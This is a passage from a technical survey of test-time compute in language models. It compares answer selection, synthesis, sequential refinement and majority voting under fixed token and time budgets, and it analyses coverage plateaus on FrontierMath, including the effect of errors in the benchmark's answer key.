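The term *m*² is the squared bias, which reflects consistent mistakes, and *m*(1 − *m*) is the variance, which reflects inconsistency between repeated ratings. Suppose single ratings put the wrong answer ahead 30% of the time. If the right answer has the higher average rating, averaging more ratings brings *m* close to 0. If the wrong answer has the higher average rating, *m* approaches 1 and the model becomes consistently wrong. Adding ratings thus has the same weakness as adding votes. Extrapolating from their measurements, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough ratings, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. In a preliminary test, using a different model as the judge reduced this bias.

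Better selection would still help the newest models. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, going from one attempt to five raises coverage by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Outside evidence makes it easier to select the right answer. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models answer questions by searching for documents, and a selector rates each attempt by how well the documents it retrieved support its answer. The selector submitted the right answer to 590 of the 616 questions (95.8%) for which some attempt was right. In 24 of the 26 failures, a wrong attempt had found documents on the right topic but drawn a false conclusion from them.

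### Writing a new answer from several samples

Selection can't succeed if every sample is wrong. A model can instead read the samples and write a new answer, which this section calls synthesis. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) proposes the simplest version, which gives the model its own earlier solutions as reference material along with the question. This could help because a solution with a wrong result may still contain useful steps.

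Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, compared synthesis with selection on identical sets of eight samples. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthesized answers, either with a prompt alone or after training for the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. "Thinking" means the sampled model writes a long chain of thought before answering.

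| Method | Samples from Qwen3-1.7B, no thinking | Samples from Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | Samples from Qwen3-8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.0 | 35.7 | 69.3 |
| Majority vote | 15.4 | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Best-of-8 with a reward model | 18.6 | 40.4 | 69.6 |
| Vote weighted by the reward model | 18.8 | 38.5 | 66.0 |
| Synthesis, prompt only | 17.8 | 44.9 | 76.7 |
| Synthesis, trained | 19.8 | 50.0 | 79.7 |
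| Coverage of eight samples | 24.5 | 61.4 | 83.5 |

The 72-billion-parameter reward model beat a plain vote only on the weakest samples. On the strongest samples, a vote weighted by its scores did worse than a single attempt. Untrained synthesis did slightly worse than voting on both sets of thinking samples. Trained synthesis scored highest in every column, though by only one point on the strongest samples. It was always below coverage, so a perfect selector would have done better.

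Synthesis can exceed coverage because the new answer does not have to be among the samples. On another competition, HMMT 2024, trained synthesis scored 17.0%, while the coverage of its samples was 16.1%. But the same 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 22.5% in a single attempt with thinking, without reading any samples. Some of the apparent repairs may therefore have been new solutions that did not draw on the samples.

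In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and to synthesize a better answer from four of its own solutions. When all four were wrong, the new answer was right 5.9% of the time, ranging from 3.4% to 9.0% across benchmarks. When exactly one was right, the new answer was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for a vote. Over five benchmarks, synthesis averaged 73.6%, compared with 71.1% for a vote among five samples, which uses the same number of generated answers.

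The 5.9% doesn't show that the model learned anything from its failed solutions, because a model can fail four times on a problem it sometimes solves. If a single attempt succeeds 25% of the time, four in a row fail 32% of the time, and the fifth still has a 25% chance of succeeding. The experiment needed a comparison with a fresh attempt. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) later made that comparison for another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model either read four of its own solutions before answering or saw only the problem, with the same settings and output limit. The sets of four solutions came from 60 competition problems, and the table gives the percentage of right answers.

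| Right answers among the four | Synthesis | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all four samples were wrong, synthesis was right in 15.5% of cases and a fresh attempt in 27.7%, so reading the wrong solutions made the model worse. When one sample was right, synthesis had a large average gain over a fresh attempt, but the gain was not statistically significant. When at least two were right, reading the samples helped a great deal. A vote scored higher than synthesis in these cases without any further generation, though that difference could be due to chance.

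Reading solutions to other problems did similar harm. The model scored 16.4 points below a fresh attempt, so the content of the wrong solutions may not be the main cause. Shorter output may also have lowered its score. After reading four wrong solutions, the model wrote 1,737 tokens on average, compared with 8,310 in a fresh attempt. It may have settled too quickly on one of the answers it had read. On the AIME problems in the test, 84.5% of its wrong answers matched one of those four, while 37.1% of the wrong answers from fresh attempts happened to match.

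The model could combine partial results in a simple case. Farmanfarmaian made up problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong solution. Synthesis gave the right answer 76.7% of the time, while fresh attempts never did. Real mathematics problems can seldom be split this way. The main result also comes from only one small model without special training, and its solutions were cut off at their first answer. When all four solutions were wrong, the two methods differed on only about 20 problems. A larger or trained model might make better use of failed solutions.

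Synthesis can still be the best method overall, since a user doesn't know how many samples are right. Suppose 30 out of 100 problems have no right sample, 20 have one and 50 have two or more. At the rates in the table, synthesis would solve about 62, a vote 51 and a fresh attempt 47. Most of the advantage of synthesis over voting comes from the 20 problems with a single right sample, where it behaves like a good selector.

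Some systems combine samples in more than one round. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), for one of the physics olympiad problems, an agent writes four solutions to each part and merges them in pairs over two rounds. For each pair, the model checks both solutions for errors and writes a corrected one. The rationale is that it is easier to tell which of two conflicting solutions is wrong than to judge one solution alone.

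*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a more general version. The model reads small random subsets of a pool of answers, writes a new answer from each, and uses the new answers as the next pool. Buvanesh and colleagues ran this for ten rounds with GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems. Accuracy rose from round to round, but final accuracy was six points lower with 128 answers per round than with 8, even though the larger pool used about 16 times the computation.

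On one problem, for example, the model had to submit a complete program, but in 5.8% of the first 128 answers it tried to call a software tool that wasn't available, which counted as a failure. The model copied the mistake into later answers, and by the last round 40% of them contained it. When the model rated the answers after each round and passed on only the better half, these failures almost disappeared and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%. With the same filter, a larger pool improved accuracy on the whole set of programming problems instead of reducing it.

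## Experiments with a fixed budget of tokens or time

Extra samples and longer chains of thought both require more computation, so a fair comparison between them has to fix a budget. Researchers usually fix the number of tokens and sometimes the time. This choice can change which method performs better.

### The same 16,000 tokens as one chain or eight

Suppose a model has 16,000 tokens to spend on a problem. It can write one chain of 16,000 tokens or eight independent chains of 2,000. If the solution takes 5,000 tokens of steps that depend on each other, only the long chain has room for it. If the solution fits into 2,000 tokens and a chain of that length succeeds 25% of the time, at least one of the eight chains will be right about 90% of the time. If the user has a good way to select the right answer among the eight, the long chain has to use its other 14,000 tokens to raise its success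 rate from 25% to about 90% to match them.

Now suppose the budget is time and the machine can run eight chains side by side at full speed.

| Budget | One chain | Eight chains |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens, 320 s | 2,000 tokens each, 40 s |
| 40 seconds | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens each |
| 320 seconds | 16,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens each |

When time is fixed, each of the eight chains can be as long as the single chain. The seven extra chains can only raise coverage, though a bad selection rule can still lower accuracy. A comparison at equal time therefore favours parallel sampling from the start, provided the budget allows up to eight times as many tokens.

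The long chain also takes somewhat more computation than the short ones for the same total number of tokens, because the model attends to all the preceding text when it generates each new token. That text includes an average of 8,000 tokens of reasoning in the long chain, compared with 1,000 in each short one.

### Refinement against voting at equal tokens

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared parallel and sequential reasoning in five open models with the same token allowance. In the parallel condition, the model wrote three, six or nine independent chains of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the sequential condition, it took the same number of steps with the same allowance, but after each step they prompted it to review its reasoning, look for errors and continue. In both conditions, a vote among the answers from the chains or steps chose the final answer.

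The sequential form scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and trailed by half a point in the other. In a separate test, Qwen3-30B answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with total budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Refinement led by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at every budget. The table shows some of the main results as percentages of correct answers.

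| Model and benchmark | Refinement, 3 steps | Refinement, 6 steps | Refinement, 9 steps | Voting, 3 chains | Voting, 6 chains | Voting, 9 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, GPQA-Diamond | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 57.6 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 66.2 | 72.7 | 76.3 | 66.7 | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| Kimi-K2, GPQA-Diamond | 74.2 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 73.2 |

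The biggest lead, 46.7 points on AIME 2025, is probably largely because of the limit of 4,096 tokens, since competition problems often need far more. A parallel chain that reaches the limit ends there, while a sequential chain can continue the unfinished solution in its next step. In those cases, the experiment measures the benefit of letting a chain finish, not of revising a finished answer. On GPQA-Diamond with six chains, four of the five models gained only 1.1 to 3.0 points from refinement.

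For Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond, sequential refinement's lead over parallel voting also shrank as the budget grew, from 7.6 points with three chains to 2.1 with nine, because voting improved and refinement hardly did. With 198 questions, the margin of error on such a difference is about ±6.6 points, assuming the two methods' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The consistency across models is therefore better evidence than any single gap. Some of the paper's figures conflict. GPT-OSS-20B scores 60.0% on AIME 2025 with six sequential steps in the main comparison, but no more than 50.0% in a later comparison of seven voting rules for the same setting. The parallel score is 46.7%, so the sequential lead is 13.3 points by the first comparison and at most 3.3 by the second.

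Voting has a clearer weakness on tasks where a short attempt almost never works. Sinha, Arun and colleagues built such a task from lookups and additions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. It then gets a few words per turn and must keep a running total of their values. The prompt contains the plan and all the facts, so the model can only make mistakes in execution.

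Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3 12B two words per turn. In one condition, the model wrote a chain of thought. In the other, it answered directly many times, until the samples contained as many tokens as the average chain, and the researchers took the majority answer. The vote did slightly better than one direct answer but much worse than the chain of thought. Sinha and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model on one artificial task. The test also put voting at a disadvantage, since the sampled answers contained no reasoning. A vote among several chains of moderate length might have done much better.

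A chain of thought makes a large difference on this task, though. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words in a turn, while R1, the version trained to reason, handled over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. In theory a transformer could learn to add long lists in one pass, so the models fail when answering directly because of what they have learned, not because of a proven limit.

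### When the longer chain is the wrong one

These results don't show that a longer chain is always better. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four open reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then compared the shortest chain, the longest chain and a random chain for each question. They left out chains that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before finishing. These are the average percentages of right answers on three mathematics competitions.

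| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The gap between the shortest and longest chains reaches 34.5 points, for LN-Super-49B. All 20 chains came from the same model with the same settings, and they differed in length by chance. A chain that hits on a good approach finishes early, while one that takes a wrong turn has to keep going back to try something else, so a long chain may be long because it went wrong. Cutting it off early would not give it the good approach, so the comparison doesn't establish that models should think less.

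Hassid and colleagues also confirm that harder questions need longer chains. The right answers to hard questions are longer than the wrong answers to easy ones, so averages over a whole benchmark can hide the pattern within each question.

A selection method based on this finding uses less compute by starting *k* chains at once, stopping the rest when the first *m* finish, and taking a vote among those *m*. With *m* = 3, it beat an ordinary majority vote at every budget and finished up to 33% sooner. With *m* = 1, it could match the majority vote with up to 40% fewer tokens, but on three of the four models the majority vote overtook it as the number of chains grew.

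With this rule, parallel sampling can shorten the wait. The average chain of R1-670B on the mathematics problems had 18,954 tokens, the shortest of 20 had 12,750 and the longest 24,615. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait 379 seconds for a single attempt, 492 for an ordinary vote among all 20, and 255 for the first chain to finish. The first chain to finish was also right more often than the single attempt.

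Fine-tuning experiments give some evidence that part of the length of a model's reasoning is avoidable. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models on the shortest of several example solutions, and both models became more accurate and wrote less. Training on the longest solutions made the models slower without a significant gain in accuracy.

To test whether the length of reasoning itself causes errors, an experimenter has to control it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this by using keywords and token budgets to ask models for more or less reasoning. Separately, they let the models choose their own length. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had (always two).

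Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without reasoning. With larger reasoning budgets, its accuracy fell to around 85–90%, and to about 80% when the distraction was Python code. While reasoning, it often reached the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant material and tried to use it. Since the researchers set the budget, the extra reasoning probably caused the drop.

The largest drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest chains to 30% on its longest when the model chose the length itself, but the decline did not appear when the researchers varied its budget. The long chains may have been a symptom of difficulty rather than a cause of errors, as in Hassid and colleagues' data.

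Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this failure. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, longer reasoning did no harm. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the version with Python code. In a grade-prediction task, a few worked examples in the prompt largely removed the problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist such distractions better. The experiment does show that longer reasoning can make some answers worse, whereas drawing extra independent samples leaves the existing answers unchanged.

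### Two ways to get stuck

Repeated sampling fails because each attempt starts from scratch, so the model is as likely to misunderstand the problem on the thousandth attempt as on the first. A longer chain of reasoning can fail because later steps build on mistakes made in earlier ones.

Sinha and colleagues showed this by planting wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often models went wrong at turn 100, even models that were almost perfect with a clean record. Larger models were no less susceptible. Removing old turns from the text helped. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were not affected by the errors, perhaps because they reasoned about each turn without referring back to earlier answers.

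Revision can get stuck in the same way. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* calls a set of answers an attractor if the revision process is unlikely to leave it after entering it. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within their first four rounds. This is good if the attractor contains the right answer. But among pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors, 15.4% had exactly one run stuck on only wrong answers. The model could find a right answer to those questions but happened to get stuck on wrong ones in one run.

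A simple calculation shows why more rounds may not help. Suppose that in each round, a run that hasn't settled has a 5% chance of settling on the right answer and a 15% chance of settling on a wrong one. After four rounds, 59% of runs have settled. However many rounds follow, only 5 ÷ (5 + 15) = 25% of runs will settle on the right answer. With eight separate runs, at least one would settle on the right answer 90% of the time.

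This may explain why the study found no consistent advantage for revision, while Sharma and Chopra found one in almost every case. With GPT-OSS-120B alone, 60 sequential answers did not reliably cover more problems than 60 independent ones. Those answers were all complete, so stopping did not hurt the parallel attempts. The study also scored coverage, which suits independent attempts, while Sharma and Chopra scored the submitted answer.

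Choosing the model for each new answer at random from GPT-OSS-120B and two weaker models reduced the share of runs trapped within four rounds by 21.2 percentage points on average. Coverage was 3.3 points higher than with parallel sampling from the same mixture. The weaker models also led runs away from right answers, so higher coverage did not necessarily improve the final answer. A schedule that balanced the mixture against the strongest model raised the accuracy of recursive self-aggregation, which merges random subsets of a pool of answers, by 2.2 points on olympiad problems. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with the most capable models, which may get stuck less often or in different places.

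### Equal time on one machine

With a time limit, the number of tokens per second matters as much as the benefit of each token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared longer reasoning with majority voting on 500 competition problems, using s1.1-32B, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning. Longer reasoning needed about 2,500 tokens to reach 83.3% accuracy, while majority voting needed about 21,600, almost nine times as many.

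Voting reached that accuracy 1.6 times faster in wall-clock time. A single chain produced 22.7 tokens per second, and batching many chains raised the total to 16 times that rate. Going from one chain to 16 raised accuracy by nearly ten points and took almost no extra time.

But increasing the number of chains to 64 added little and made each step slower, because the chip had to read the stored intermediate results of every chain as well as the model's parameters. Given more time, longer reasoning did better than voting for most of the models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't trained to write long chains and gained little from them. For that model, voting was more efficient in both tokens and time.

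These results apply to someone who has a machine to themselves. A commercial service already fills its batches with other customers' requests, so extra chains take up capacity that it could sell. On some machines, extra chains also slow generation considerably. In the earlier calculation for Llama 2-13B, a user with a deadline could run 16 chains, but each would be only a quarter as long as a single chain run alone.

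### Whether speed buys accuracy

Gardner (2026), in *Why speed wins*, uses the same arithmetic to argue that generating tokens faster makes a model more accurate, because it can reason for longer within the time a user is willing to wait. He writes for Cerebras, the chip company behind the first version of OpenAI's Ultrafast, which sells fast inference and so has a commercial interest in the argument. He says Cerebras runs at up to 15 times the speed of NVIDIA's GPUs, and concedes that each extra reasoning step adds less as accuracy approaches its peak.

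The article contains no measurements of accuracy at different speeds. One of its examples is AlphaSense, a market research platform that can process 100 times as many documents in half the time. This is a gain in volume and doesn't show whether the platform's conclusions are right more often.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by speeding up QwQ-32B by a factor of up to 1.64 with speculative decoding, which in theory leaves its answers unchanged. Under a time limit, the faster version's accuracy was up to 7.5% higher because it could write a longer chain of thought before time ran out.

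The benefit of faster inference depends on when the deadline falls. Sharma and Chopra's results give a rough estimate, if the models used their full token allowance and wrote 50 tokens per second. Three sequential steps would then take about four minutes. With a four-minute deadline, doubling the speed would allow six steps, and tripling it would allow nine. Qwen3-235B's score on AIME 2025 would rise from 15 right answers out of 30 to 23 at double speed, then fall to 21 at triple speed. Qwen3-30B's score on GPQA-Diamond would rise from 65.2% to 65.7% and then 66.2%. At the original speed, the deadline interrupted many of Qwen3-235B's solutions, while Qwen3-30B had already solved most of the questions it could.

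On a task like the one with the apple and the orange, using the extra speed for more reasoning would make Claude Opus 4 less accurate. The faster service would still be useful if the user took the short answer instead.

Deadlines can also be uncertain, as when a price moves or a game continues while the model is thinking. Suppose an opportunity disappears at a random moment, after ten seconds on average, and disappears at the same rate however long it has lasted. The chance that a right answer arrives in time is

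success = accuracy × e^(−n / 10v)

where *n* is the number of tokens and *v* the output speed. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 80% of the time with 1,000.

| Reasoning | Success at 50 tokens per second | Success at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 49% | 59% |
| 1,000 tokens | 11% | 70% |

The model should answer quickly at the lower speed, even though a longer chain would make it more accurate, and use the longer chain at the higher speed. Of the gain from 49% to 70%, ten points come from delivering the short answer sooner and eleven from switching to the longer chain. If a rival also gets faster, opportunities may disappear sooner, which would remove part of the gain.

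### What chess programs gain from time

Chess programs offer a much longer record of time turned into strength. Players' strength is measured on the Elo scale, on which a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the available points, and a lead of 50 means 57%.

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, one of the designers of the chess machine Belle, had versions of it play each other that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Searching five half-moves ahead instead of four added more than 300 Elo points, but searching nine instead of eight added only about 120.

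A typical position has about 35 legal moves, but a well-ordered search can ignore most lines, so searching one half-move deeper takes about √35, or roughly six, times as long. That is about 2.6 doublings of time, so by this estimate the gain per doubling fell from more than 115 points to fewer than 50. Later doublings still helped, but each took as much additional time as all the earlier search combined and added fewer points.

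Extra time helps chess programs more reliably than it helps language models. The rules of chess are exact, so a program that looks further ahead follows each line correctly, and the extra time seldom makes its play worse. A language model can make a mistake at any step of a longer chain of reasoning and then build on it. Diminishing but positive gains are therefore about the best to expect from faster inference alone, unless a token or time limit has been cutting solutions short.

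### A larger model or more samples

The same amount of compute can also run a larger model. Generating one token takes roughly two operations for each of the model's *N* parameters, so *k* samples of equal length require compute proportional to 2*Nk*. One answer from a model with 70 billion parameters takes as much compute as ten from a model with 7 billion, or 70 from a model with 1 billion.

Roberts and colleagues asked how a developer should train a model if users have a fixed amount of compute for each question. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. After fitting formulas to 106 small models, they concluded that the developer should instead train a much smaller model on far more text and let users draw more samples from it. Models they then trained this way did better than models that followed the rule, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning.

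All of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple enough for such models to attempt. More importantly, they measured coverage, which is whether any sample was right, and not whether the system could select a right one. Suppose that on some problem the 70-billion-parameter model is right 60% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 20%. Ten samples from the small model include a right answer 89% of the time. To match the large model's 60%, the system has to select a right answer at least 67% of the time when the samples include one. A good set of tests would select that reliably, but a majority vote might not.

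The small model may also need more tokens per answer. If it needs twice as many, the budget covers only five samples and coverage falls to 67%, so even a perfect verifier would give it only a small lead. Actual prices also affect the comparison. In the SELF-POT experiment, one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at each mathematics problem was cheaper and more accurate than three by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

A short deadline is a reason to use a small model, because it has fewer parameters to read and generates text faster. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% on the competition problems within ten seconds, while a 32-billion-parameter model scored 82.3% but had a limit of one minute.

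Long tasks favour the large model. Sinha and colleagues calculate how many steps a model can complete if it gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects an error. The number of steps it completes with probability *s* is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With *s* = 0.5, a model that is right 99% of the time per step gets through 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time gets through 693. On a 693-step task, the weaker model succeeds in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. It would need about 730 attempts, and a verifier that recognises a success, to match a single attempt by the stronger model. Even if the stronger model costs ten times as much per token, its single attempt is about 73 times cheaper than the weaker model's 730.

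## Measuring whether repeated attempts reach a plateau

The point where a plot of score against number of attempts levels off is an imperfect guide to when to stop making more attempts. The curve can level off for reasons that have little to do with the model's reasoning. It can also seem to climb steadily even when each further gain takes far more attempts than the last.

### Four curves that look alike

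In the simplest case, coverage has stopped rising. The model has solved every problem it has a realistic chance of solving, and further attempts fail on the rest. Running it faster or more often then solves no more problems, though a better model or different tools might.

A curve of submitted answers can look just as flat when coverage is still rising but conversion is falling, as happened in Brown and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Better selection would have helped there, but the curve alone doesn't show that.

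A curve also flattens when a benchmark has almost no unsolved problems left. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% and 68.7%. The extra attempts added a similar number of points for each model, 11.2 for Astra and 12.8 for Sol, but they removed 93% of Astra's failures and 29% of Sol's. Astra has only 0.8 points left to gain, so its curve has to be nearly flat after four attempts, regardless of what the model could do on harder tasks.

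The horizontal axis can cause the opposite mistake. Researchers usually plot attempts on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same width, so a straight line means that each equal gain takes twice as many additional attempts as the one before. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, solved 80 of 290 very hard mathematics problems in one run, 99 in two, 117 in four, 130 in eight and 142 in sixteen. These results form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the second run added 19 problems and the last eight added an average of 1.5 each. If every further doubling added another 12 problems, solving all 290 would take about 80,000 runs.

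### GPT-5 on FrontierMath

The 290 problems come from FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

As of October 2025, the best single run on Tiers 1–3 had solved 29% of the problems. To see how many more could be solved with repeated attempts, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. The table shows coverage and the gain in percentage points from each doubling of the number of runs, with ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs for comparison.

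| Runs | GPT-5, coverage | Gain | ChatGPT Agent, coverage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

For both systems, the gain shrank by about one percentage point with each doubling of attempts. If that continued, GPT-5 would gain another half point from the next doubling and then nothing, so Epoch AI put GPT-5's cap below 50%. ChatGPT Agent would gain about six more points.

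Epoch AI then pooled these runs with 79 others, mostly of other models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models solved many of the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs included only one that nothing else had solved. ChatGPT Agent had 14 such problems, probably because it could search the web, so a new tool widened coverage more than repetition did. To estimate a cap on what all the models of the time could solve together, Epoch AI started with the 57% and added the further gains it expected from GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It also added a gain for the remaining models combined, which it assumed would equal ChatGPT Agent's. The total was 70%, which Epoch AI described as guesswork.

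The figure depends heavily on how the gains shrink. Suppose each gain is a fixed fraction of the previous one, as in Levi's formula with a ceiling. For GPT-5 the fraction is about 0.73, which leaves four points to gain and a cap of about 50%, close to Epoch AI's. For ChatGPT Agent it is about 0.83, which leaves 20 points to gain and a cap of 69%, compared with Epoch AI's six points and 55%. Using those numbers in Epoch AI's sum would raise the cap for all models to about 100%, which is effectively no cap.

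### What 132 failures prove

As a check, Epoch AI randomly selected ten of the problems that no model had solved in any run and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them, bringing the total to 132 failed attempts per problem.

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 132 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^132, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.2%. The usual rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of failures, gives 2.3%. We can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 2.3% for such a problem, but not that it is zero. This bound is a little too strict because Epoch AI chose problems whose first 32 attempts had all failed. The 100 new attempts alone give a bound of 3.0%.

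Epoch AI gives an example of a problem that 100 attempts could miss. If a solution takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each one right half the time, *p* is 1 in 1,024, and an even chance of success takes 709 attempts. Epoch AI would count such a problem as within reach, but 100 attempts would fail to solve it 91% of the time. With 100 attempts at each of ten such problems, all ten would go unsolved 38% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with all ten being within reach in this sense.

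The sample of ten is also limited evidence about the rest of the 125 unsolved problems. Suppose GPT-5 was certain to solve 31 of the 125 within 100 attempts. A random draw of ten would still miss all 31 about one time in twenty, and solving them would add 11 percentage points of coverage. Epoch AI concluded only that another 100 attempts would not uncover a "gold mine" of solvable problems, which seems right if a gold mine means more than a quarter of the unsolved ones.

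### Newer models and a faulty answer key

Most of the published follow-up work concerns Tier 4, which is harder than the problems in the October experiment. In an early test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the tier's 48 private problems in each of two runs, and eight distinct problems across both. The table shows later results on the benchmark.

| Model and number of runs | Tier 4 problems solved | Solved at least once by any model so far |
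|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, one run | 6 of 48 (13%) | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, one run | 15 of 48 (31%) | 17 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4, ten runs | 18 of 48 (38%) | 20 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra, corrected set | 40 of 41 (97.6%) | 41 of 41 |

Some of this progress came from better reliability and some from solving new problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 previously solved problems, plus four that no model had solved before. One author of a problem that was still unsolved thought that models failed on it because they made a plausible assumption and didn't try to prove it. A habit like that keeps *p* low no matter how many times the model tries. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting yielded one newly solved problem.

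OpenAI reported Astra's 97.6% score. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra solved the last remaining problem in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The Tier 4 curve is now flat because the benchmark has no unsolved problems left. Harder mathematics remains, and Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra scored 3% on a set of open problems, at $300 per problem.

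OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which might have inflated its models' scores. There is no sign of this in the earlier results, where GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 it did not.

Corrections to the benchmark further complicate the comparison. When Epoch AI estimated the 70% cap, it allowed for errors in 10% of the problems. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the June outcome as 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. In total, the changes affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* adds that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

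If the answer key is wrong, a right answer counts as a failure every time, and the problem looks like one beyond the model's ability. Suppose that a third of the 290 problems, about 97, had such errors and that all of them were among the 125 that no model had solved. Then only 28 sound problems were unsolved in October 2025, and the models had solved 85% of the sound ones, not 57%. Of the ten problems that GPT-5 attempted 132 times, about eight would have been faulty. If the errors were instead spread evenly over solved and unsolved problems, about three of the ten would have been faulty. Either way, errors in the benchmark probably caused part of the apparent ceiling.

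Corrections can't explain all of the later progress. In Tier 4, 31 of the original 50 problems needed no correction, and at least 29 of those were private. Models had solved 20 private problems by the time of GPT-5.4. At least nine private problems that needed no correction were therefore still unsolved, and newer models have since solved all of these.

None of this tests the forecast directly, because its 70% cap applied to October 2025 models on Tiers 1–3. The closest comparison is GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 50% on those tiers before the corrections, slightly more than the share GPT-5 had solved at least once in 32 runs. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists only Tier 4. Testing the forecast would require rerunning the October 2025 models on the corrected problems.

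### Whether training on attempts widens coverage

Developers can also use repeated attempts to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at each training problem, a program checks the answers, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This usually raises pass@1. Researchers disagree about whether it also enables a model to solve problems it could not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts.

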